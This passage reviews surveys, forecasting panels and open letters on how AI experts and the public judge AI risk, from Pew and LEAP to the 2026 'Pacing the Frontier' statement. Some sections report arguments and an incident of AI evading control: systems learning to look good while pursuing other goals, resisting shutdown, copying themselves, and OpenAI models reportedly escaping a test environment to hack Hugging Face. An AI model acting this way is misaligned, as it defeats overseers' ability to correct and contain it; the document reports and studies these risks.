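The most detailed comparison of experts and the public in the United States is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew, a polling organisation that does not take policy positions, surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI-related conferences who lived in the United States and confirmed that their work concerned AI. The conferences covered business, policy, social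 science and ethics as well as technical research, so the sample includes some of the people Margaret Mitchell had criticised the Expert Survey for leaving out. Pew weighted the public's answers to match the adult population, but it could not weight the experts' answers because there are no reliable figures on the makeup of AI experts as a whole.

Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with only 17% of the public. Of the public, 51% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. AI would benefit them personally, according to 76% of the experts and 24% of the public. Many experts make their living from AI, which could explain part of this last difference.

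On several specific harms, however, experts and the public hardly differed. Seventy percent of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. Both groups worried more that government regulation would be too lax than that it would go too far. They differed more on job losses, which highly concerned 56% of the public but only 25% of experts. Yet experts were more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, at 62% compared with 33% of the public.

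O'Donovan and colleagues report a similar pattern. Fewer than 1% of their researchers thought that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the UK public, but both groups most often chose the same three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The team describes this overlap as a surprising convergence on risk. However, the groups could rank these harms alike without being equally worried about them. Pew asked how concerned people were, so its results are better evidence on this question, and they support the claim of convergence for misinformation and bias but not for jobs.

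Expert opinion also depends on who is in the sample. In Pew's survey, 63% of the male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the female experts. Those figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the experts were men, and in the UCL survey 81% of respondents were. If half of Pew's experts had been women, with the same views within each group, about 50% would have expected a positive effect instead of 56%. The imbalance makes experts seem somewhat more optimistic than a balanced group would, but it can't explain the gap between them and the public, of whom 17% expected a positive effect. Views also differed by employer, with 60% of experts at universities having little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those who worked at companies.

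Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared reactions to particular futures. They wrote 71 one-line scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat", and gave each participant a random 15 of them. The 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public judged how likely each scenario was, how risky, how beneficial and how good or bad overall. (The "perception gaps" in the title are differences between the two groups' own views. They have nothing to do with what the public thinks experts believe.)

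On average, the experts thought the scenarios were more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. The experts also gave less weight to risk, relative to benefit, when judging whether a scenario was good or bad overall. An expert and a member of the public could therefore agree about how risky and useful a technology is and still disagree about whether to welcome it. The two groups had similar views on AI that makes medical diagnoses and on criminal uses of AI, but very different views on AI that decides court cases or makes political decisions.

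The 119 experts each rated 15 of the 71 scenarios, so each scenario received only about 25 expert ratings on average, compared with about 235 from the public. The overall pattern combines nearly 1,800 expert ratings and is more reliable than the result for any one scenario. Still, 119 academics are a small group, and most of the scenarios were far less grave than extinction, so the experts' average rating can't establish how worried experts are about the worst outcomes.

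### General AI and the pace of development

People who doubt that advanced AI is coming soon often cite a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society for AI researchers. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 475 members answered, and 76% of them said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. When asked to choose, 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly.

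Some of those members would surely answer differently today, because AI has changed a great deal since they were surveyed. In the summer of 2025, an OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems have since gone well beyond competition problems. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, hosted a workshop on AI systems that improve themselves.

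Whether this progress proves the 76% wrong depends largely on what counts as a current approach. Developers have used more computing power, but they have also changed how they train models, notably by rewarding them for solving problems through long chains of reasoning. This could count as either scaling up or a new approach. People also use the result to support broader claims than the question covered. A researcher could think that scaling alone will fail, expect someone to find the missing idea within ten years, and be very worried about the consequences. The result is therefore compatible with the UCL finding that about half of AI researchers consider AGI inevitable, and it is not direct evidence about danger.

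Researchers who believe AGI is coming don't all agree on what to do about it. In the UCL survey, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. These may largely be different people, with some fearing AGI and many others looking forward to it. The researchers who did not think AGI inevitable worried more about hype, which 10% of them named.

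Among all UCL respondents, four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed, according to the newsletter Tech Brew (2025). Disagreeing is a mild position, since someone content with the present speed would also disagree. The 2023 Expert Survey gave people a choice of speeds, and nearly as many preferred slower progress as preferred faster. The technology news site The Decoder reports that 27% preferred the current pace, 15.6% wanted "much faster" progress, and about 5% wanted "much slower" progress.

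More than half of the AI researchers in a survey that Sandle reported on 7 November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, which could mark a large shift. Searches of news sites, the wider web and preprint archives did not turn up the original report, its sponsor, its sample or the wording of its questions. Without these, it is unclear whether the respondents were a cross-section of the field or people who already cared about safety.

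The wording could matter as much as the sample. The 2023 question was about AI progress in general and the new one was about frontier systems, so a researcher who wants the largest models to slow down and medical AI to speed up might answer them differently. A slowdown "until developers can show that their systems are safe" would also be easier to support than one with no conditions, and either would be easier to support than a permanent halt. If the question combined slowing and stopping in one answer, almost everyone in the majority could want only a modest delay.

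## Forecasting panels and studies of why experts disagree

Most of the surveys described so far contacted many researchers once and recorded their first answers. Forecasting panels have fewer members, whom the organisers choose, question repeatedly and ask for written reasons. Where events settle a question, the organisers also score the answers. In some studies the members read or debate one another's arguments before answering again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of this kind of work, suggests that returning to the same people may help to separate genuine changes of mind from noise. The results of a one-off survey may differ from the previous year's only because it reached different people.

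Panels can't show how common a view is, though, because the organisers pick the members. A panel's median is the judgement of one group, which has usually thought about the question for longer than people who answer an emailed survey.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in the summer of 2025 and plans to run it for three years. Its experts are AI scientists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly about world politics.

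The ninth round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. They most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

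Fifty deaths is roughly the toll of one very bad train crash, so a forecaster could give this question a high probability without fearing for humanity. The panel also considered a far larger disaster, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive (over 800 million) within a five-year period. The table gives the experts' median estimates, including the ones without any assumption about AI progress, which come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

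| AI kills more than 10% of people | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | No assumption | If AI progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

For the year 2050, then, the same panel gave 62% for one kind of AI disaster and 2% for another.

The 5% estimate for 2100 equals the median on the Expert Survey's extinction questions, but the two concern different events. Only LEAP's question covers disasters that most people survive, and only the Expert Survey's questions cover a future in which AI systems take permanent control without killing many people. A panellist who gives LEAP's broader category 5% should give extinction alone less than 5%.

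Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt governments to act. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of a catastrophe this large to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Some panellists thought AI would play a part in nearly any future catastrophe, while others saw war and disease as large dangers even without AI.

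The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, covered AI's long-run impact. The panellists used a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI's impact will be at level 8 by 2040, and another 35% to levels 9 and 10 combined. A high level can be good or bad. Over the next 20 years, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 42% of the public. Superforecasters were the most optimistic group about AI overall, but they also gave the highest probability to a deadly or very costly accident.

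Panellists had also answered the question about impact nine months earlier. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Since these averages cover the same people, a change in who replied can't explain the rise. Most of the 264 changed their answers by less than one level.

The median expert also gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, a majority of LEAP panellists will agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050. This wording lets the institute settle the question without a perfect test for AGI, but respondents have to predict their colleagues' opinions, which is not quite the same as predicting AGI. The institute made a mistake with a question of this type when it presented the panel's first results in *Introducing LEAP*, and corrected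 its report after readers objected.

Experts on the panel disagree with one another and are also unsure of their own forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in the early forecasts to differences between experts, and about half to the range of outcomes that each expert considered possible. Many of these experts would therefore not be very surprised if a colleague with a different forecast turned out to be right.

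### How earlier forecasts turned out

Before LEAP, the institute ran a larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and disease, who made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for disasters from any cause by 2100. Experts put the chance of a global catastrophe at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while superforecasters put them at 9% and 1%.

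By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. The experts had given AI's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters had given it 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters. People who favour the lower risk estimates could argue that superforecasters have proved their skill, but these results don't support that argument for AI.

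Over all the questions, the experts' accuracy was nearly identical to the other group's, and both groups overestimated green technology. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule of always predicting no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a reason to prefer a panel's median to one famous person's estimate.

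The tournament's organisers hoped to learn whether accurate forecasters worry more or less about the far future, but they found no relationship. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold clearly different views on the risks by 2100 from the least accurate quarter. Most of the 38 questions had little to do with extinction, and skill at predicting things like hydrogen prices may not help in forecasting it. So far, neither side has much reason to claim, based on the scores, that its estimates of extinction deserve more trust.

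LEAP's forecasts have had less time to be tested, but a similar pattern has appeared. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own as a LEAP panellist, and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts were closer but also underestimated it. In the panel's first wave, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. At least some results from the 2024 round of the Expert Survey are now public, and Todd links to them. The survey's median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem of this kind.

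These errors were about what AI can do. According to Todd, most forecasters were right that it would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. A forecaster who underestimates capabilities may therefore still be right about how slowly they change the world, and the speed of that change matters more for some arguments about catastrophe.

### The Delphi study and its threshold

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously and without meeting, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a senior colleague, and reading the reasons can clear up disagreements that arise only because experts understood a question differently.

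The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* went through three such rounds in late 2025, and the results appeared in June 2026. For each of 24 risks, from false information to AI weapons, they divided probability among five levels of harm that it might cause by late 2030. For 18 risks, the average probability of the highest level, "catastrophic", was above 10% under business as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons. Five risks stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed practical countermeasures.

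The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is far lower than the threshold for deaths. US government agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they weigh the costs of new rules, and at that rate $100 billion corresponds to fewer than 10,000 deaths. Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage.

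Ordinary crime may also be enough to reach the financial threshold. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025. Five years at that rate would come to nearly $105 billion in the United States alone. AI would be responsible for only part of this, but an expert who added up worldwide losses over five years could reasonably rate AI-assisted fraud as a catastrophic risk without expecting anybody to die. Two of the five risks that stayed above 10% with countermeasures were environmental harm and "inequality and unemployment", and it is easier to imagine these causing huge financial losses than a million deaths.

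The Delphi researchers acknowledge much of this. They write that some experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% threshold, which they chose only for convenience. They also report means rather than medians. The study is good evidence that its experts expect many kinds of serious and expensive harm, but it provides only weak evidence about mass death.

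The threshold doesn't explain every difference between the two panels. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 15% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave one of their 24 risks, by itself, a higher chance than that, even though their threshold was the same for financial damage and far higher for deaths. The use of means, the inclusion of intangible harms and the choice of experts could all have contributed.

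News coverage can also misreport a probability as a share of people. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) said that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities, but the figure was the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm from such capabilities. If every expert had answered 21.5%, all of them would have considered this harm possible.

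### Two pictures of what AI is

Some studies have examined the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. Field asked 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students how far they agreed with nine statements, most of them common objections to worrying about AI. The answers fell into two clusters, which Field calls the views of AI as a "controllable tool" and as an "uncontrollable agent". In the first, people who agreed that future AI systems "will be tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that misbehaving AI can always be switched off. In the second, people who expected advanced AI to develop drives for control and self-preservation tended to agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

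These clusters group beliefs, and the evidence that people fall into two separate camps is weaker. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At 0.25, knowing someone's answer to one statement helps only a little in guessing the other. More than three-quarters of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned, so many people with a "tool" view must share that opinion.

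The survey also measured how well respondents knew AI safety terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, like staying switched on. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves 16% who knew a little. More respondents were familiar with the "alignment problem", the challenge of getting AI to pursue what people value, and 47% knew it well or fairly well.

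Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Yet 51% of respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Many of them evidently accepted the idea without knowing the term. Specialists don't all know the same machine learning terms either, and 41% of respondents had little or no knowledge of Markov random fields, a standard statistical tool.

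### Sceptics and worried forecasters work together

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute gave 22 people eight weeks to find out why they disagreed about the risks of AI. It chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts in relevant fields who were worried about AI. The participants read, wrote, and held debates over video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

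The two groups hardly converged. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said that politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to the danger, so the sceptics' arguments did not account for the whole fall. The journal Risk Analysis later published the study as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

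The definition of existential catastrophe was narrow. It covered extinction, or a collapse that kept either the human population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. A world in which AI systems ruled over a large and prosperous human population would not have counted.

Participants searched for "cruxes", questions that events will settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. In the institute's example, someone with an estimate of 25% gives an event a 20% chance of happening. If the event happens, they will lower their estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, they will raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the two figures average 25%, as they must for a consistent forecaster. A question is a strong crux for both sides when its answer should bring their estimates much closer together.

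No question they found did this. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. By the participants' own figures, learning the answer would, on average, shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The question matters to sceptics because most distrusted theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would move them. Years of progress without such abilities would reassure the worried group.

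Both groups thought powerful AI was likely to arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI and the worried group gave 40%, so much of their disagreement about this century is about how quickly AI's effects will come.

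Sceptics did not consider the risk negligible. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of disaster was 1% or 25%.

### The arguments on each side

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail against expecting a sudden catastrophe in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They say that before people can use what AI does in a laboratory, companies have to build products, and then workers, managers and lawmakers have to change how they operate. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and power companies demand proof that a system is reliable.

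They also deny that intelligence by itself brings power, because an AI system can act only through the access that people give it. Businesses have strong reasons not to deploy systems they can't control. Engineers already manage unreliable components by limiting permissions, monitoring behaviour and adding ways to stop a process, and these methods don't require an AI with perfect values. They think society should prepare for accidents and misuse as they appear, and that drastic measures such as restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

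Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work led to modern AI, think this comparison with earlier technologies fails because electricity has no goals, while AI companies are trying to build systems that plan and act by themselves. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argue in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) that nobody knows how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Training rewards behaviour that looks good to the people or programs judging it, so a capable system might learn to look good while pursuing something else.

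A system with almost any long-term goal would then have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not achieve the goal once it was off. It could try to win people's trust, obtain money and copy itself to other computers. Hinton often adds that digital systems can share what they learn directly, so thousands of copies could each study something different and all acquire the results. Businesses and armies would also have reasons to give AI more control, since those that kept a human in every decision might lose to faster rivals. On this argument, the AI would not have to be malicious, and even a modest chance of losing control is a reason to act early if the loss would be permanent.

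Recent events partly support both sides. Capabilities have advanced faster than nearly all forecasters expected, which weakens any argument that relies on dangerous AI being far away. But AI has had only small effects on the wider economy so far, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's test, so the prediction has not failed, but AI would not have to improve much more to prove it wrong.

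Slow adoption also protects people only from dangers that depend on adoption. An AI company can use its own systems to develop better ones without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise. Defenders of the normal-technology view can reply that research has bottlenecks too, such as the time experiments take, and that a powerful system inside a company still needs a way to gain power outside the company. Neither side can yet settle this with an example, because the argument is about systems more capable than any that exist.

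The disagreement may also show a limit of single probabilities. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have one on three others. A cautious person could say the chance of rolling a star is one in six, while someone else could say it might be as high as four in six. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that AI risk mostly involves this kind of ignorance. A sceptic who counts only demonstrated dangers and a worried researcher who counts everything not yet ruled out could give very different numbers on the same evidence. The sceptics in the 2023 project tended to discount long theoretical arguments, so this probably describes part of their disagreement.

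### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Field found a weak link between knowing about AI safety and worrying about AI. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was larger between people who did and didn't know the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of those who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

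Safety researchers account for some of this difference. Field's averages for them are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven rated the statements. Their average on the off-switch statement was so low that none of the seven can have agreed with it. The group that knew scalable oversight probably had between 20 and 26 members. If it included all seven safety researchers, a little over 20% of its other members agreed. That is still well below 41%, but there would be fewer than 20 of these other members, so chance could explain the difference.

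Even a strong link would not show which came first, since worried people may go looking for the arguments. Most of Field's safety researchers came through an AI safety fellowship that also funded the survey, and people seldom apply for such a fellowship unless they already take the subject seriously. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an older survey by Müller and Bostrom, shows how much the choice of group can matter. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of reaching human level. The median estimate was 90% among people recruited through conferences on artificial general intelligence and 50% among a group of the most cited AI researchers.

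An experiment can separate the two explanations better than a correlation can. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people remained at that stage, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Reading a brief passage also gives people far less knowledge than experience in a field does.

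*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that after about an hour of argument and discussion at the Harvard event in March 2026, nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the topic raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Hearing the case does seem to move newcomers, at least in the short term. But if familiarity with the arguments were the main cause of concern, people who knew more about them should have given higher estimates before the talk, and their estimates were not clearly higher. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the speaker, Nate Soares, co-wrote both the book and the study.

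The 2023 collaboration is the clearest evidence that unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain scepticism. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could summarise the other side's arguments well, yet they still put the risk at 0.12%. The institute had picked them because they were sceptical, while the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community had recommended the worried participants. Because both groups were selected for their opinions, the study can't show how an average AI researcher would respond to the same 80 hours, but it does show that some people understand the case for alarm and reject it. Unfamiliarity may still explain some of the scepticism among researchers who have never looked into the question, and a fair test would give a random sample of them the time to do so.

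## Signed statements and public warnings from AI researchers

A public statement about AI shows which researchers were willing to sign a particular text. It can't be used to work out what share of the field agrees, because nobody records how many people saw the text and decided not to sign. If 350 of 20,000 researchers sign, the other 19,650 might agree but never have heard of the statement, agree but dislike the organisers, or think it is nonsense, and the list of names would be the same in each case. Because researchers choose whether to sign, those who do probably feel more strongly about the subject than their colleagues.

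Organisers who want many signatures have a reason to choose wording that people with different views can accept. The exact wording is therefore worth checking, because signers have often agreed to less than a headline suggests.

### The letter and the statement of 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter. The signers called on AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

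Yann LeCun refused to sign the letter and said he disagreed with its premise. Margaret Mitchell and three other critics of large language models objected that the letter drew attention to hypothetical dangers and away from harm that companies were already causing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune (2023). None of the leading labs paused, and Musk had founded his own AI company, xAI, that same month.

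Two months later, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a statement only one sentence long. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk beside nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers to whole societies. The organisers wanted it widely known that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run three of the leading AI companies. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that more than 350 researchers and executives signed.

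Altman had rejected the March letter but signed this one-sentence statement, which didn't ask his company to do anything specific. It also doesn't say how likely extinction is, so a person who puts the chance at 1% could sign it as easily as one who puts it at 50%. Bengio signed it and also leads the International AI Safety Report, which, as Veiga notes, describes the likelihood, nature and timing of losing control of AI as "unusually ambiguous". A person can consistently call a danger a priority while being very unsure how large it is.

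LeCun answered that the most common reaction of AI researchers to such prophecies was "face palming". Neither his claim nor the list of signers showed what share of AI researchers held each view. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, sent out later that year, was a much better way to measure this.

### The 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence

In October 2025, a statement from the Future of Life Institute called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The introduction lists extinction among the possible dangers, but the signed text does not mention it.

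Hinton and Bengio signed again, along with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people have signed. Anybody could sign, so this number is weaker evidence of what experts think than the few hundred signatures from 2023.

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign the call for a ban, though all three had signed the earlier statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies were trying to build very advanced AI, so a ban would have affected them far more than the earlier statement did. Not signing does not show that someone thinks the risk is low, since even a very worried researcher might refuse because a ban seems impossible to enforce.

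### *Pacing the Frontier*

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. It concerns the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

The signers write that AI could lead to "a dramatically better future", but they see a real risk that progress "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They say competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One such tool might let companies check that their rivals are keeping to an agreed limit.

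The text does not mention extinction, give a probability of disaster or call for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The text is broad enough that people with different views signed it. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that people must coordinate to slow it down if they are to survive. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. A third OpenAI employee opposed any permanent stop and looked forward to a future shared with artificial superintelligences. Mowshowitz quotes the last two in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and argues that the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because fewer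 people would have signed a more explicit text.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought the statement was too soft. He said that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that a bridge with such odds of collapsing would be closed immediately. His summary leaves out people such as LeCun, whose estimate is below 0.01%, but he is right that a reader could finish the statement without learning that many of its signers fear AI could kill everyone.

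The site lists the best-known signers first, including Amodei, several other founders of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Altman and Hassabis are not among the first twenty, but *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman said that week that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

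### What share of the companies' staff signed

Unlike most such statements, *Pacing the Frontier* was signed by employees of a few known companies, so it is possible to estimate what share of each company's staff signed. In figures reproduced by Mowshowitz, Andrew Trask counted the names from each company on the evening of 28 July and divided them by the company's number of employees on LinkedIn.

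| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| **All three** | **4.2%** | **26,259** | **1,095** |

The figure for Anthropic looks sound. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts staff costs at $107,000 per worker each month, which implies about 5,300 workers. LinkedIn probably overstates the size of OpenAI, which had about 4,500 staff in March and planned to reach 8,000, according to Fortune (2026). The share of signers would be 7.8% with 4,500 staff or 4.4% with 8,000. The true share for Google DeepMind may be below 1.9%, because the list gives the employer only as "Google" and some of these signers work in other parts of the company.

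Using the lower figures for OpenAI, a reasonable estimate is that about 5% of employees across the three companies signed. More people signed in the following days. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted on 28 July, contains 1,134 names, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports 1,324 by 2 August.

The share of employees who agree is at least as high as the share who signed, and could be many times higher. The statement had been public for only a few days, and some employees may have stayed silent to avoid trouble at work. Nearly a quarter of the signers on the copied list are anonymous, which suggests that some had that concern. The staff totals used to calculate the share also include sales, legal and office staff. Some of them signed too, including a recruiter and an account executive, but Mowshowitz believes that organisers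 concentrated on senior people, and far more than 4% of the most prominent ones signed.

Anthropic's share is five times Google DeepMind's. Its staff may well be more worried, but they could also sign knowing that their chief executive had signed and that the company approved. The comparison doesn't show how much each of these mattered. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that there was "such strong consensus" across rival companies. The people who signed certainly agreed, but we can't infer from the number of signatures that the nineteen in twenty who didn't sign agreed too.

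### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a large body of text. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his public posts, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at 10%.

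Coxon also wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger said the company did not yet have a plan for ensuring that AI far more intelligent than people reliably pursues what people intend. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%.

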